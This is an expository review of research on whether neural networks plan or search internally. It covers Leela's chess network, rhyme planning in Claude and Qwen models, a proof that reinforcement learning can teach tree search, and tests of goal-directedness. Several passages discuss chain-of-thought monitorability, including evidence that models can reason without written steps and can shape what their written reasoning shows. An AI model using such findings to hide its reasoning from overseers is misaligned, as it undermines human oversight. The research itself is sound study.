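Leela plays training games against itself and runs a search before each move. The network guides the search with two outputs. Its policy gives each legal move a probability, and its value output predicts the result of the game. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set out the rule the search uses to choose which move to explore next. In each position it follows the move with the highest score:

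Score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average predicted result of the positions explored after the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has visited it, and c sets how much weight P gets.

Suppose c is 2 and the search has made 100 visits, 90 to a quiet move (P = 0.6, Q = 0.2) and 10 to a sacrifice (P = 0.1, Q = 0.5). The quiet move scores 0.2 + 2 × 0.6 × 10/91 = 0.33 and the sacrifice scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 × 10/11 = 0.68. The search therefore explores the sacrifice next, even though the policy gave it a low probability.

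When the search stops, each move's share of the visits becomes the training target for the policy. If a move received 600 of 800 visits, its target probability is 0.75. As with AlphaGo Zero, a network could match these targets without looking ahead.

### How well a network plays without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without search. They used Stockfish, a leading chess program that does search, to estimate the value of every legal move in every position from 10 million online games. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these 15 billion values. To play, the program uses the network to predict the value of each legal move and picks the move with the highest value.

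The table compares this transformer with other programs in a tournament. Under the Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available game points.

| Program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's policy, no search | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's policy, no search | 2292 | 88.6% |
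| Leela with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the transformer's score. The transformer also reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski avoid that label in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) because nobody has tested such networks in slow games. Strong play doesn't require a search program around the network, but search still helps a lot, raising Leela's rating by 566 points.

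The results don't show whether the transformer searches internally. With the number of weights held fixed, smaller versions solved 55% of puzzles with two layers, 41% with four, 80% with eight and 81% with 16. Look-ahead needs several layers in sequence, but a good set of heuristics might need them too.

The transformer's errors are more informative. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that most of its losses to other programs each came from a single tactical blunder that a search a few moves deep should catch. In won positions, it could also start one winning line and then switch to another. This happened partly because the training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, so a mate in three looked no better than a mate in five, but it also shows that the program doesn't carry a plan from one move to the next. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move in such positions,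 so the ratings include a little outside search. The transformer's failure to foresee draws by repetition is weaker evidence about planning, because its input leaves out the earlier moves.

Unfamiliar positions are also harder for these networks. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, the smallest transformer's rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found that a network of 270 million weights still chose legal moves in positions very unlike its training data, and good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. In Chess960 and other variants, it adapted its strategy somewhat but played worse than programs that search. These networks evidently learn something more general than a list of positions but less adaptable than search.

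### Evidence of look-ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela's network without its search program. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can study which squares matter to a decision.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning line, and keeps about 22,500 that simple heuristics were unlikely to solve. A much weaker network had to give each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%, while Leela had to give each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, so that there was a clear third move (the player's second) to look for. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives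 checkmate on h4.

If Leela looks ahead to the rook move, activity at h4 should affect its decision to move the knight. The researchers tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that ruined the best move for Leela but hardly affected the weaker network's choice. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced its activity at one square in one layer with activity from the altered board. Replacing activity at the third move's destination in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the test produced an average reduction of only 0.55.

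To choose the first move by looking ahead, the network also has to use information about the third. In a transformer, attention heads carry information between positions, which here are the squares of the board. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. Cutting that connection reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting all 4,095 of the head's other connections at once.

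Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of its destination square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, which suggests that the network uses these heads to compute the piece's next move.

Finally, a probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Together, the tests are good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose its current move.

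Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have a precise account of how the look-ahead works. They studied one line of play at a time, so they didn't test whether the network compares lines, as search requires. They also note that they chose unusually complex positions and that chess itself may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do. Their selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original set, and the effects were weaker when the reply landed elsewhere.

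### Further ahead, and along more than one line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for moves further ahead. For the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, accuracy was low but still higher than on an untrained network.

How far ahead the network looks depends on the position. Replacing activity at the fifth move's destination had a strong effect when the third and fourth moves landed on the same square, as in a second sacrifice. It had almost no effect when the fourth and fifth moves landed on the same square. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more when it didn't. The same patterns of squares produced similar effects early and late in a line, so the network seems to reuse some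 of the same mechanisms from one step to the next.

Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line, using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave the first moves of two lines, A and B, a probability of about one half each. Replacing activity at the destination of B's third move often made Leela more likely to choose A's first move, and vice versa. The network was therefore using later moves from both lines.

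This comes close to search, but the experiment didn't identify a value for each line or show that the network compares such values. The positions were also unusual, because Cruz chose ones with two nearly equal options. Cruz says the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned many two-sacrifice patterns might show some of the same effects.

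### Correct moves that the network doesn't play

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, whereas Sandmann and colleagues looked for puzzles in which the network prefers the right move at an earlier layer but ends up playing a different one. They call these puzzles "forgotten". To find the network's preferred move at a given layer, they switched off the contribution of every later layer and used the policy output to convert the remaining activity into move probabilities.

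There were 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones that met essentially the same difficulty criteria. In each forgotten puzzle, Leela confidently plays the rest of the solution if it is given the first move. About 87% of the solutions involve a sacrifice and nearly half end in checkmate, but in 68% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead.

The look-ahead tests gave similar results on forgotten puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. A more demanding test used only forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer preferred the correct move. Cutting one attention head's connection from the third move to the first removed that preference in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when the head's other connections were cut instead. Also cutting a similar connection in a second head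 raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds because information can travel by other routes, but they don't show how many of the forgotten solutions came from look-ahead rather than a lucky heuristic.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the change of move to a learned preference for safe play. They scored moves with an old version of Stockfish that measures features such as king safety and threats separately. The network's later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected its own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

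They then tested whether this preference causes the errors. They calculated which change in activity would strengthen the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activity in the second-to-last layer the opposite way. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

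This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. But the same intervention also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than recover answers that earlier layers found and later layers dropped. Puzzles usually reward forcing moves, so a more aggressive network should do better on them for that reason alone.

### Whether training asked for the safe move

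Leela's policy learns to match a search, so the errors might come from the search itself. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on every puzzle and compared its visit counts with the network's probabilities.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of search visits on the correct move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Median probability of the correct move, second-to-last layer | 26.2% | 46.9% |
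| Median probability of the correct move, final layer | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Puzzles where the second-to-last layer matches the search better | 77.5% | 7.3% |
| Average predicted chance of winning, before the correct move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Average predicted chance of winning, after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

The search would have trained the network to play the correct move in nearly every forgotten puzzle. But these exact positions probably never came up in training, so the network had to generalise from others, where the safe move was usually better. The final layer improves the network's play on solved puzzles but worsens it on forgotten ones.

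The network's predicted chances of winning complicate the claim that it had already solved the forgotten puzzles. Before the correct move, its value output gives a loss a higher probability than a win, and this changes only after the move is played. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the value output predicts results given how the network is likely to play, so a low value is consistent with a policy that usually misses the winning move. A low value also fits a weaker reading, in which look-ahead supplies some evidence for the sacrifice but doesn't establish that it wins.

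### Competition inside one network

Leela's network therefore contains both look-ahead and stored preferences, and both affect the same move. Unlike arbitration in the animal theories, this competition saves no computation, because the final layer revises the move probabilities after the look-ahead has taken place. There is also no evidence that the layer's correction depends on which source is more reliable in the current position, and the correction seems to be one that is right on average.

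Running the search program can overcome Leela's stored preference, much as people can overcome theirs when they have time to think. With a budget of eight positions, the full program found the correct first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles. This rose to 92.0% with 128 positions and 99.1% with 2,048. When the researchers took the policy from the second-to-last layer instead, the program found the correct move in 75.3% of these puzzles with eight positions. The stored preference slows the search for these moves because the program first explores moves that the policy favours.

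Removing the preference would probably be a mistake. In games without search, moves read from the second-to-last layer earned a rating of 1670, while the full network reached 2268. Miłosz and colleagues tested this more directly on a newer Leela network. When it failed a puzzle, the correct move was its second choice 71% of the time. Further training through self-play without search, with a penalty for abandoning moves the original network rated as promising, raised its puzzle score from 93.9% to 94.9% without lowering its playing strength. Training on puzzles alone improved its tactics more but lowered its rating by about 260 points. That training may have damaged other skills, but the drop suggests that some preferences that hurt the network in puzzles help it win ordinary games.

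## Planning in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In its basic training, it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. It can work out what to write either by computing inside the network before each token, as the Sokoban and chess networks do before each move, or by writing out its reasoning and reading it back.

### Why predicting the next token can reward preparation

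Sometimes the next token depends on a later one. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" probably continues with "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate the noun to get the article right. Suppose that 80% of such sentences continue with "a" and 20% with "an". A model that uses only these rates gives "an" a probability of 0.2 and has a loss of log₂(1/0.2) = 2.3 bits whenever "an" comes next. A model that anticipates the noun might give the correct article a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.15 bits. Across all these sentences, anticipating the noun saves an average of 0.57 bits per article.

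Training can also reward preparation that doesn't help predict the next token. In a transformer, later positions use activity from earlier ones. Training on an error in the last word of a line therefore also adjusts the weights that produced activity many words before, and can strengthen earlier activity that would have made the last word easier to predict.

However, during this training the model reads the real text regardless of what it predicted (a practice called teacher forcing). If it fails to anticipate "an", it still reads "an" next, and "accountant" becomes easy to predict. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give this as a possible reason why models face little pressure to plan. They suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output might create more pressure, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

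### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Planning is useful for writing a rhyming couplet, because the second line has to both make sense and end with a rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised most of the line and picked a rhyme at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" before starting the line.

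The researchers broke the model's activity down into features that each respond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features steered the model towards a line that suited "habit" instead. Words earlier in the line changed too, because the "rabbit" features had also promoted the comparison that begins with "like".

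In another test, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The next line ended with that word in 70% of cases. A couplet about moonlight ended with "the path of a lone white rabbit". This is good evidence that the model can use a planned word to build a line. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some plans, or the model may sometimes write a line without planning its ending.

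### Planning and model size

Hanna and Ameisen distinguish two effects that a planned word can have. In forward planning, a representation of the word causes the model to produce it later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write words before it that make it fit. A model completing "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin" and later produce it because of that representation. This is only forward planning, since "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

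They tested both effects in five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). In the task with "a" and "an", every model usually got "a" right, but the two smallest always chose "a". Accuracy on "an" rose with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80%.

Smaller models can fail even when they are able to work out the later word. In a similar task, models had to complete "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate the answer but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

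To test whether planned words affected the choice of article, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features representing words such as "accountant" that were active before the model chose the article. Switching these features off made the models less likely to choose "an" where they had previously been right. Multiplying the features' activity by five made "an" much more likely where the models had been wrong, even in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting random features didn't help.

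Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", so the planned word seems to matter mainly when the model has to override its usual response. This resembles a stored policy that planning occasionally corrects, although the experiment provides no evidence that the model evaluates whether a correction is worthwhile.

The "accountant" features seem to affect the choice of "an" mostly through intermediate features for choosing an article, rather than by the simpler route of directly raising the score for "an". When the researchers froze all the other features, so that the planned word could act only directly, most of the effect disappeared. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but this explanation is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the planned number affects the verb.

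The same models planned much less when writing couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of 985 opening lines with a full rhyme. It usually wrote most of the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end, features that detect the end of a line of poetry directed its attention back to the first line's last word, and the model retrieved the sound it had to match.

When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, then steered the model towards the new rhyme. The model reached it about equally often from either line, so the altered wording did little to make that rhyme more likely.

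The researchers did find some planning over short phrases. For instance, a feature for "night" sometimes became active before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated such features in the middle of ordinary stories, larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that suited the word. But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

The results suggest that language models learn to plan for particular tasks without first acquiring a general planner. Models often have to choose an article, such as "a" or "an", which requires looking only slightly ahead. Couplets are rarer, so a separate mechanism for them may reduce the training loss too little for a small model to learn it.

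### Information that doesn't drive the output

Larger models don't necessarily plan a line at its start. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined couplets in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They distinguished between a representation that a probe can use to predict the rhyme and a causally active planning site, where changing the activity changes the rhyme.

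Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, and their advantage over probes at the next word generally grew with model size. In Gemma-3, the largest advantage at any layer rose from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. But in ordinary prose, probes predicting tokens eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

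Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a prompt whose first line ended in a different sound. For example, they changed "fright" to "fear" and checked whether the model's second line now rhymed with "fear". They did the same at the last word of the first line. The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when they replaced the activity in all layers at once.

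| Model | Replacement at the last word | Replacement at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the rhyme information at the line break. No other model, including those not shown, exceeded 7% there. In the largest Gemma model, five attention heads carried most of this information from the last word to the line break, around the thirtieth of its 62 layers. The estimates are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each, but the difference between this model and the others is very large.

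A Llama model more than twice as large has no planning site at the line break, so size alone evidently doesn't produce one. The other models may instead attend to the first line's last word when they produce the rhyme. A model could do this with a stored rule, without selecting a word in advance.

These results don't rule out all planning in the other models. A plan formed at the last word would also change when the researchers replaced the activity there, so they couldn't distinguish it from a simple record of the sound. The result for Gemma also doesn't establish backward planning, because Ma and Rui measured whether the rhyme changed, not whether the earlier words made it more suitable.

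### Whether any of this is search

Haiku's "rabbit" features meet part of the definition of a plan representation, since researchers can read a future word from them and change the line by editing them. But a planned ending is much less than a sequence of future actions, because the model may represent the word that ends the line without representing the words leading up to it.

The model has two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", and can fall back on the second, which comes closer to search. To show that it searches, researchers would also need evidence that it compares the lines each word would lead to. A simpler process could activate every word that fits the sound and subject, then use the most strongly activated one. The experiments support the view that models do some preparation for later words, and that Haiku does some working backwards from a chosen ending, but they don't establish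 search.

### Search in written reasoning

A model that writes before it answers has more room to search. One pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, but each written token becomes input for the next pass, so writing adds the sequential steps that many searches need. The Sokoban network similarly gains time to compute when it paces. The text also provides the memory that many searches need, since it can hold an intermediate result, a list of options or a note that an approach failed.

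Researchers call this text a chain of thought. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* describes the usual way to train a model to reason like this.

In this 2026 paper's recipe, developers first train the model to imitate long worked solutions. They then use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely.

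This can reward search even though the program never evaluates the reasoning. Suppose a model that answers immediately with its first approach is right 30% of the time. If it can recognise a wrong result and make up to three independent attempts, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Training will then favour the text that leads it to check its work and start over.

The benefit depends on how well the model evaluates its attempts. If it always accepts correct results but also accepts half of the wrong ones, its chance of success falls to 44%. If it accepts and rejects at random, trying again doesn't help. Reward on the final answer can therefore strengthen evaluation as well as persistence. But it can't easily separate useful steps from useless ones within a successful attempt, so it may reinforce both.

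Written reasoning also makes language models more comparable to animals, because they can save computation by stopping early on easy problems. If training penalises long answers, the model has to balance accuracy against the amount of computation it uses, much as in the VPI rule.

A model could still produce phrases like "let me try another approach" by imitating people who wrote them. The first stage of training encourages such imitation. Knowing whether reward alone can produce a search procedure would be more informative.

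### A proof that reward can teach search

In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that reinforcement learning can teach a transformer to search in a simplified setting. An agent starts at the root of a hidden tree in which every branching point (internal node) has k branches. The goal is at the end of one branch. At each step, the agent sees which node it has reached and whether that node is internal, a dead end or the goal. It can then go down a branch or back up. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. An illegal move, such as trying the same branch twice, ends the episode with no reward.

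The natural solution is depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. The agent goes down an untried branch, and goes back up when it reaches a dead end or has tried every branch below its current node.

A small transformer can do this with two attention heads. One retrieves the moves the agent has already made at the current node and lowers their scores. The other uses the record of node types to favour going up at dead ends and down at internal nodes. Once the agent has tried every branch at a node, all the downward moves have low scores, so going up has the highest score.

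Yang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can find these weights, starting from zero and without examples of successful searches. Training follows a curriculum that begins with trees one level deep and then moves to trees with two levels. The proof divides the process into phases:

1. The model learns to go down from the root and back up from dead ends, but can't yet tell which branches it has tried.
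2. It quickly learns to avoid tried branches, but does so unreliably when its history is long.
3. It follows all the rules for one-level trees with high confidence.
4. The first attention head focuses increasingly on moves made at the current node, and failures become rarer still.
5. On two-level trees, the model learns to leave an internal node after trying everything below it.

The last phase is necessary because a one-level tree never requires the agent to leave an internal node. A model trained only on such trees gets stuck in the first large branch it enters. On a two-level tree with k branches per node, it succeeds only if that branch contains the goal, which has a probability of 1/k. On a three-level tree, it must enter the right branch twice, so its chance is about 1/k². With ten branches per node, these chances are 10% and 1%.

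The agent gets stuck because, with the weights learned in the first stage, each move down a branch also raises the scores of the other branches. This helps the agent keep exploring from the root, but at a lower node it can keep the scores of downward moves too high even after the agent has tried them all. Training on two-level trees corrects this. The agent can then search deeper trees, up to a chosen maximum depth, with a success rate as close to 1 as desired.

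The curriculum lets gradient descent improve the model in small steps, because each stage rewards part of the search before the whole procedure works. But the proof doesn't show that training on deep trees from the start would fail.

The result also depends on strong assumptions. Yang and colleagues set most of the attention weights to zero in advance, so that one head can only match nodes and retrieve actions, while the other can only match and retrieve node types. They also assume that the representations of different nodes don't overlap, that the goal is equally likely to lie down any branch, and that k is large. The proof uses the exact average gradient, whereas real training would estimate it from sampled attempts. In the second stage, only the weights that turn past moves into scores are trained. The researchers did use sampled attempts in simulations with three branches per node, and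 the weights developed broadly as the proof predicts.

Yang and colleagues also prove that if some branches are more likely to contain the goal, and later rewards count for slightly less, the optimal policy searches those branches first. They prove that their transformer can carry out this search, and in simulations it learned to do so through training. Its learned preferences among branches guide the search without replacing it, just as the policy output guides search in Leela's full program.

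The task leaves out much of what makes written reasoning hard. The environment signals when the agent has reached a dead end, while a model working on a mathematical proof usually has to judge whether an approach has failed. The agent also explores by moving through the tree, without first predicting where a branch leads. The theoretical result therefore explains how reward can teach a model to remember failures and backtrack, but not how a model learns to evaluate an unfinished idea.

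### Training at one depth or several

To evaluate a course of action before trying it, a model needs to know which actions are possible and what they do. In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how the length of training examples affects this knowledge. They trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on planning problems such as Blocksworld, in which a gripper rearranges stacks of blocks. Given a starting position and a sequence of actions, the model had to list every action that was possible next.

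One version was trained only on sequences of six actions, and another on the same number of examples with a mixture of two, four and six actions. Across nine kinds of problem, an average of 42.9% of the first version's lists were completely correct, compared with 67.8% of the second's.

This average overstates the benefit somewhat, because it covers only nine of the 13 kinds of problem the researchers tested. Mixed training did better on ten of the 13, equally well on one and slightly worse on two. Several of the omitted problems were so hard that both versions scored close to zero.

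The tests also used sequences of two, four and six actions, so the model trained only on six was tested on lengths it hadn't seen. This made a large difference in a related experiment in artificial worlds, where the model had to predict the final state after up to 16 actions. Mixed training averaged 99.0% and training on 16 actions alone averaged 64.4%, but almost all of that gap came from shorter sequences. On sequences of 16 actions, the two differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

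Training on long sequences therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learns the rule for a single step. This fits the proof about tree search, where training at one depth also failed to produce a general procedure. But Long and colleagues trained the model on correct answers, without reinforcement learning, and it never had to choose a plan. Their experiment tests knowledge that a planner would use, and doesn't show that training on mixed depths teaches a model to search.

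### Reasoning without written steps

If a model practises written reasoning for long enough, it might start to do the same reasoning inside the network. People often stop saying the steps aloud as a task becomes familiar. Researchers can deliberately train a model to make this change, as in the earlier work on transformers that first write out their steps and then learn to do without them. It's less clear that ordinary practice has the same effect.

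OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how different parts of training affect a model's ability to reason without writing. Certain changes to the network's architecture improved this ability, as did lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) in the base model, the model that exists before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could instead increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains.

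These findings suggest that unwritten reasoning improves mainly because the base model becomes more capable. They give little support to the idea that practice at written reasoning teaches the network to do the same computation internally. Researchers could test that idea directly by training a model to solve one kind of problem with written reasoning, then checking whether its answers without written reasoning improve more on that kind than on an equally hard kind it hasn't practised.

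draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity do more without written reasoning. Perplexity is a measurement, though, and whatever lowers it may also give the network more capacity to compute. The post also cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token. Looping would give the network more steps in sequence without any writing, as it does for the Sokoban network. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* 

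from October 2026 cites work in which GPT-6 Astra solved complex reasoning tasks with no chain of thought.

A choice is habitual if it ignores the outcome's current value, whether or not the model writes out its reasoning. The Sokoban and chess networks write nothing, yet both represent future moves and use them to choose the present one. Conversely, a model can recite a memorised solution at length, or write reasons that have little to do with how it reached its answer.

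A version of the devaluation test could help distinguish planning from habit in language models. Researchers could describe an unfamiliar set of choices and their consequences, ask for an immediate answer, then state that the best outcome has become worthless and ask again. A model that switches to the next-best choice without first writing out any reasoning is responding to the outcome's current value. It might still do so without search, as an agent with a successor representation can. Determining whether language-model agents pursue goals over longer tasks would require separate tests.

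Claude 3.5 Haiku can work through an intermediate step without writing it down. It correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Anthropic's researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which then helped produce the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas, so the model was both working out the answer and recalling it in the same pass.

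## Changing what a trained agent pursues

When an agent behaves badly, its developer can retrain it or try to edit whatever inside it produces the behaviour. Before editing, the developer needs to find out whether the behaviour depends on a represented goal. If the agent chooses actions to reach an outcome, changing the value it assigns to that outcome should change every action that serves it, even in situations the developer never examined. An agent that applies a stored policy may have no such value to change, so the developer has to replace the responses themselves.

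### Devaluing an outcome for a network

Outcome devaluation can work for artificial agents, provided the agent can detect the change. A rat learns that it no longer wants pellets by eating them. A network with frozen weights and no reward signal in its inputs can't detect that an experimenter has set a reward to zero. It will act as before whether or not it plans, so its unchanged behavior would not be evidence of habit.

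Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a version of the rat devaluation test for language-model agents, which they have not yet run. Two identical copies of an agent learn to respond to cues for rewards, one with brief training and the other with extended training. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. As with rats, the final test gives no feedback.

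The silent version is closer to the rat experiment and needs the same precautions. The agent has to receive the worthless outcome without making the trained response, and the experimenter has to compare how the agent then responds for that outcome with how it responds for one that kept its value. The comparison matters even more for a network because the same weights produce many responses, so an update that lowers the value of one outcome might weaken responding in general.

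Telling the agent that an outcome's value has changed is quicker and needs no change to the weights. The message has to name the outcome rather than the response. An agent can use "Blue tokens are now worthless" only if it knows which response earns blue tokens. Telling it to "stop choosing the left button" would only test whether it follows instructions.

A language model has also been trained on much text about habits, and may behave as a reader of that text would expect. Schulz and Scheuber suggest two checks. The experimenter can ask models from other developers to predict the result in advance, and a result they predict doesn't count as evidence. The experimenter can also test a "told copy", which is the same model given a written account of the trial-and-error training instead of the training itself. If the told copy behaves like the trained agent, the experimenter can't attribute the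 behaviour to the trial-and-error training. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 published studies, and none of those that used a language model had run either check.

The silent and spoken versions may differ even in the same agent. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people learned to fear a face by receiving a shock after it, by watching someone else receive one, or by being told that one would follow. All three groups reacted when they could consciously see the face. When it appeared too briefly for that, the people who had only been told about the shock did not react.

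An agent that keeps responding for a worthless outcome may do so because it has a poor record of what its responses earn, or because the cue triggers the response too strongly. The proposal's main purpose is to separate these two explanations, which compete as accounts of compulsive behaviour in people:

| Explanation | Effect of training length | Knowledge of what each response earns | After silencing the link from cue to response |
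|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | persists after brief and extended training alike | impaired | still persists |
| Excessive habit | persists only after extended training | intact | adjusts to the devaluation |

The last column is the most informative because silencing changes the network but not its input, so a difference in what the agent reads from its input cannot explain the result. But silencing requires an agent whose planning and habit components researchers can tell apart. Researchers could remove the control network from the agent that Moskovitz and colleagues built because it was separate from the start. Nobody has found such a division in an ordinary language model.

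An agent with a successor representation could pass a devaluation test without planning, so the experimenter should also test how the agent responds to a change in the transitions. For example, the experimenter could keep the tokens' values the same and reveal that two doors late in the task have swapped places. Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment that tested a change in transitions with people.

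### Measuring goal-directedness

Existing measurements of goal-directedness in language models mostly ask a different question, which is how hard a model tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as the share of a model's relevant ability that it puts to use:

Goal-directedness = (R − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

R is the model's average score on a task, R_random is the score from choosing at random, and R_full is the score the model would get if it used its abilities fully. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, the model's own towers average 16.5 cm, and the model would average 17.5 cm if it used its abilities fully. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17.5 − 15), or 0.6.

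To estimate R_full, the researchers tested each ability separately. Blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had an error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. A model could measure a block as often as it liked. The researchers recorded the model's error when it only had to estimate one height, then simulated a builder who made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, models divided blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random disruptions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

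Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in the spring of 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below what its measured abilities allowed.

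A high score on this measure doesn't establish the kind of goal-directed control that devaluation tests for. A model that stacked blocks by a well-practised routine could score 1, much as an overtrained rat efficiently presses a lever for food it still wants. A low score is ambiguous too. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short, and a model with that aim could serve it by stopping its measurements early.

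In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked inside the model. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on navigating to a goal through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. These results suggest that the model responds to where the goal is rather than to how a particular grid looks.

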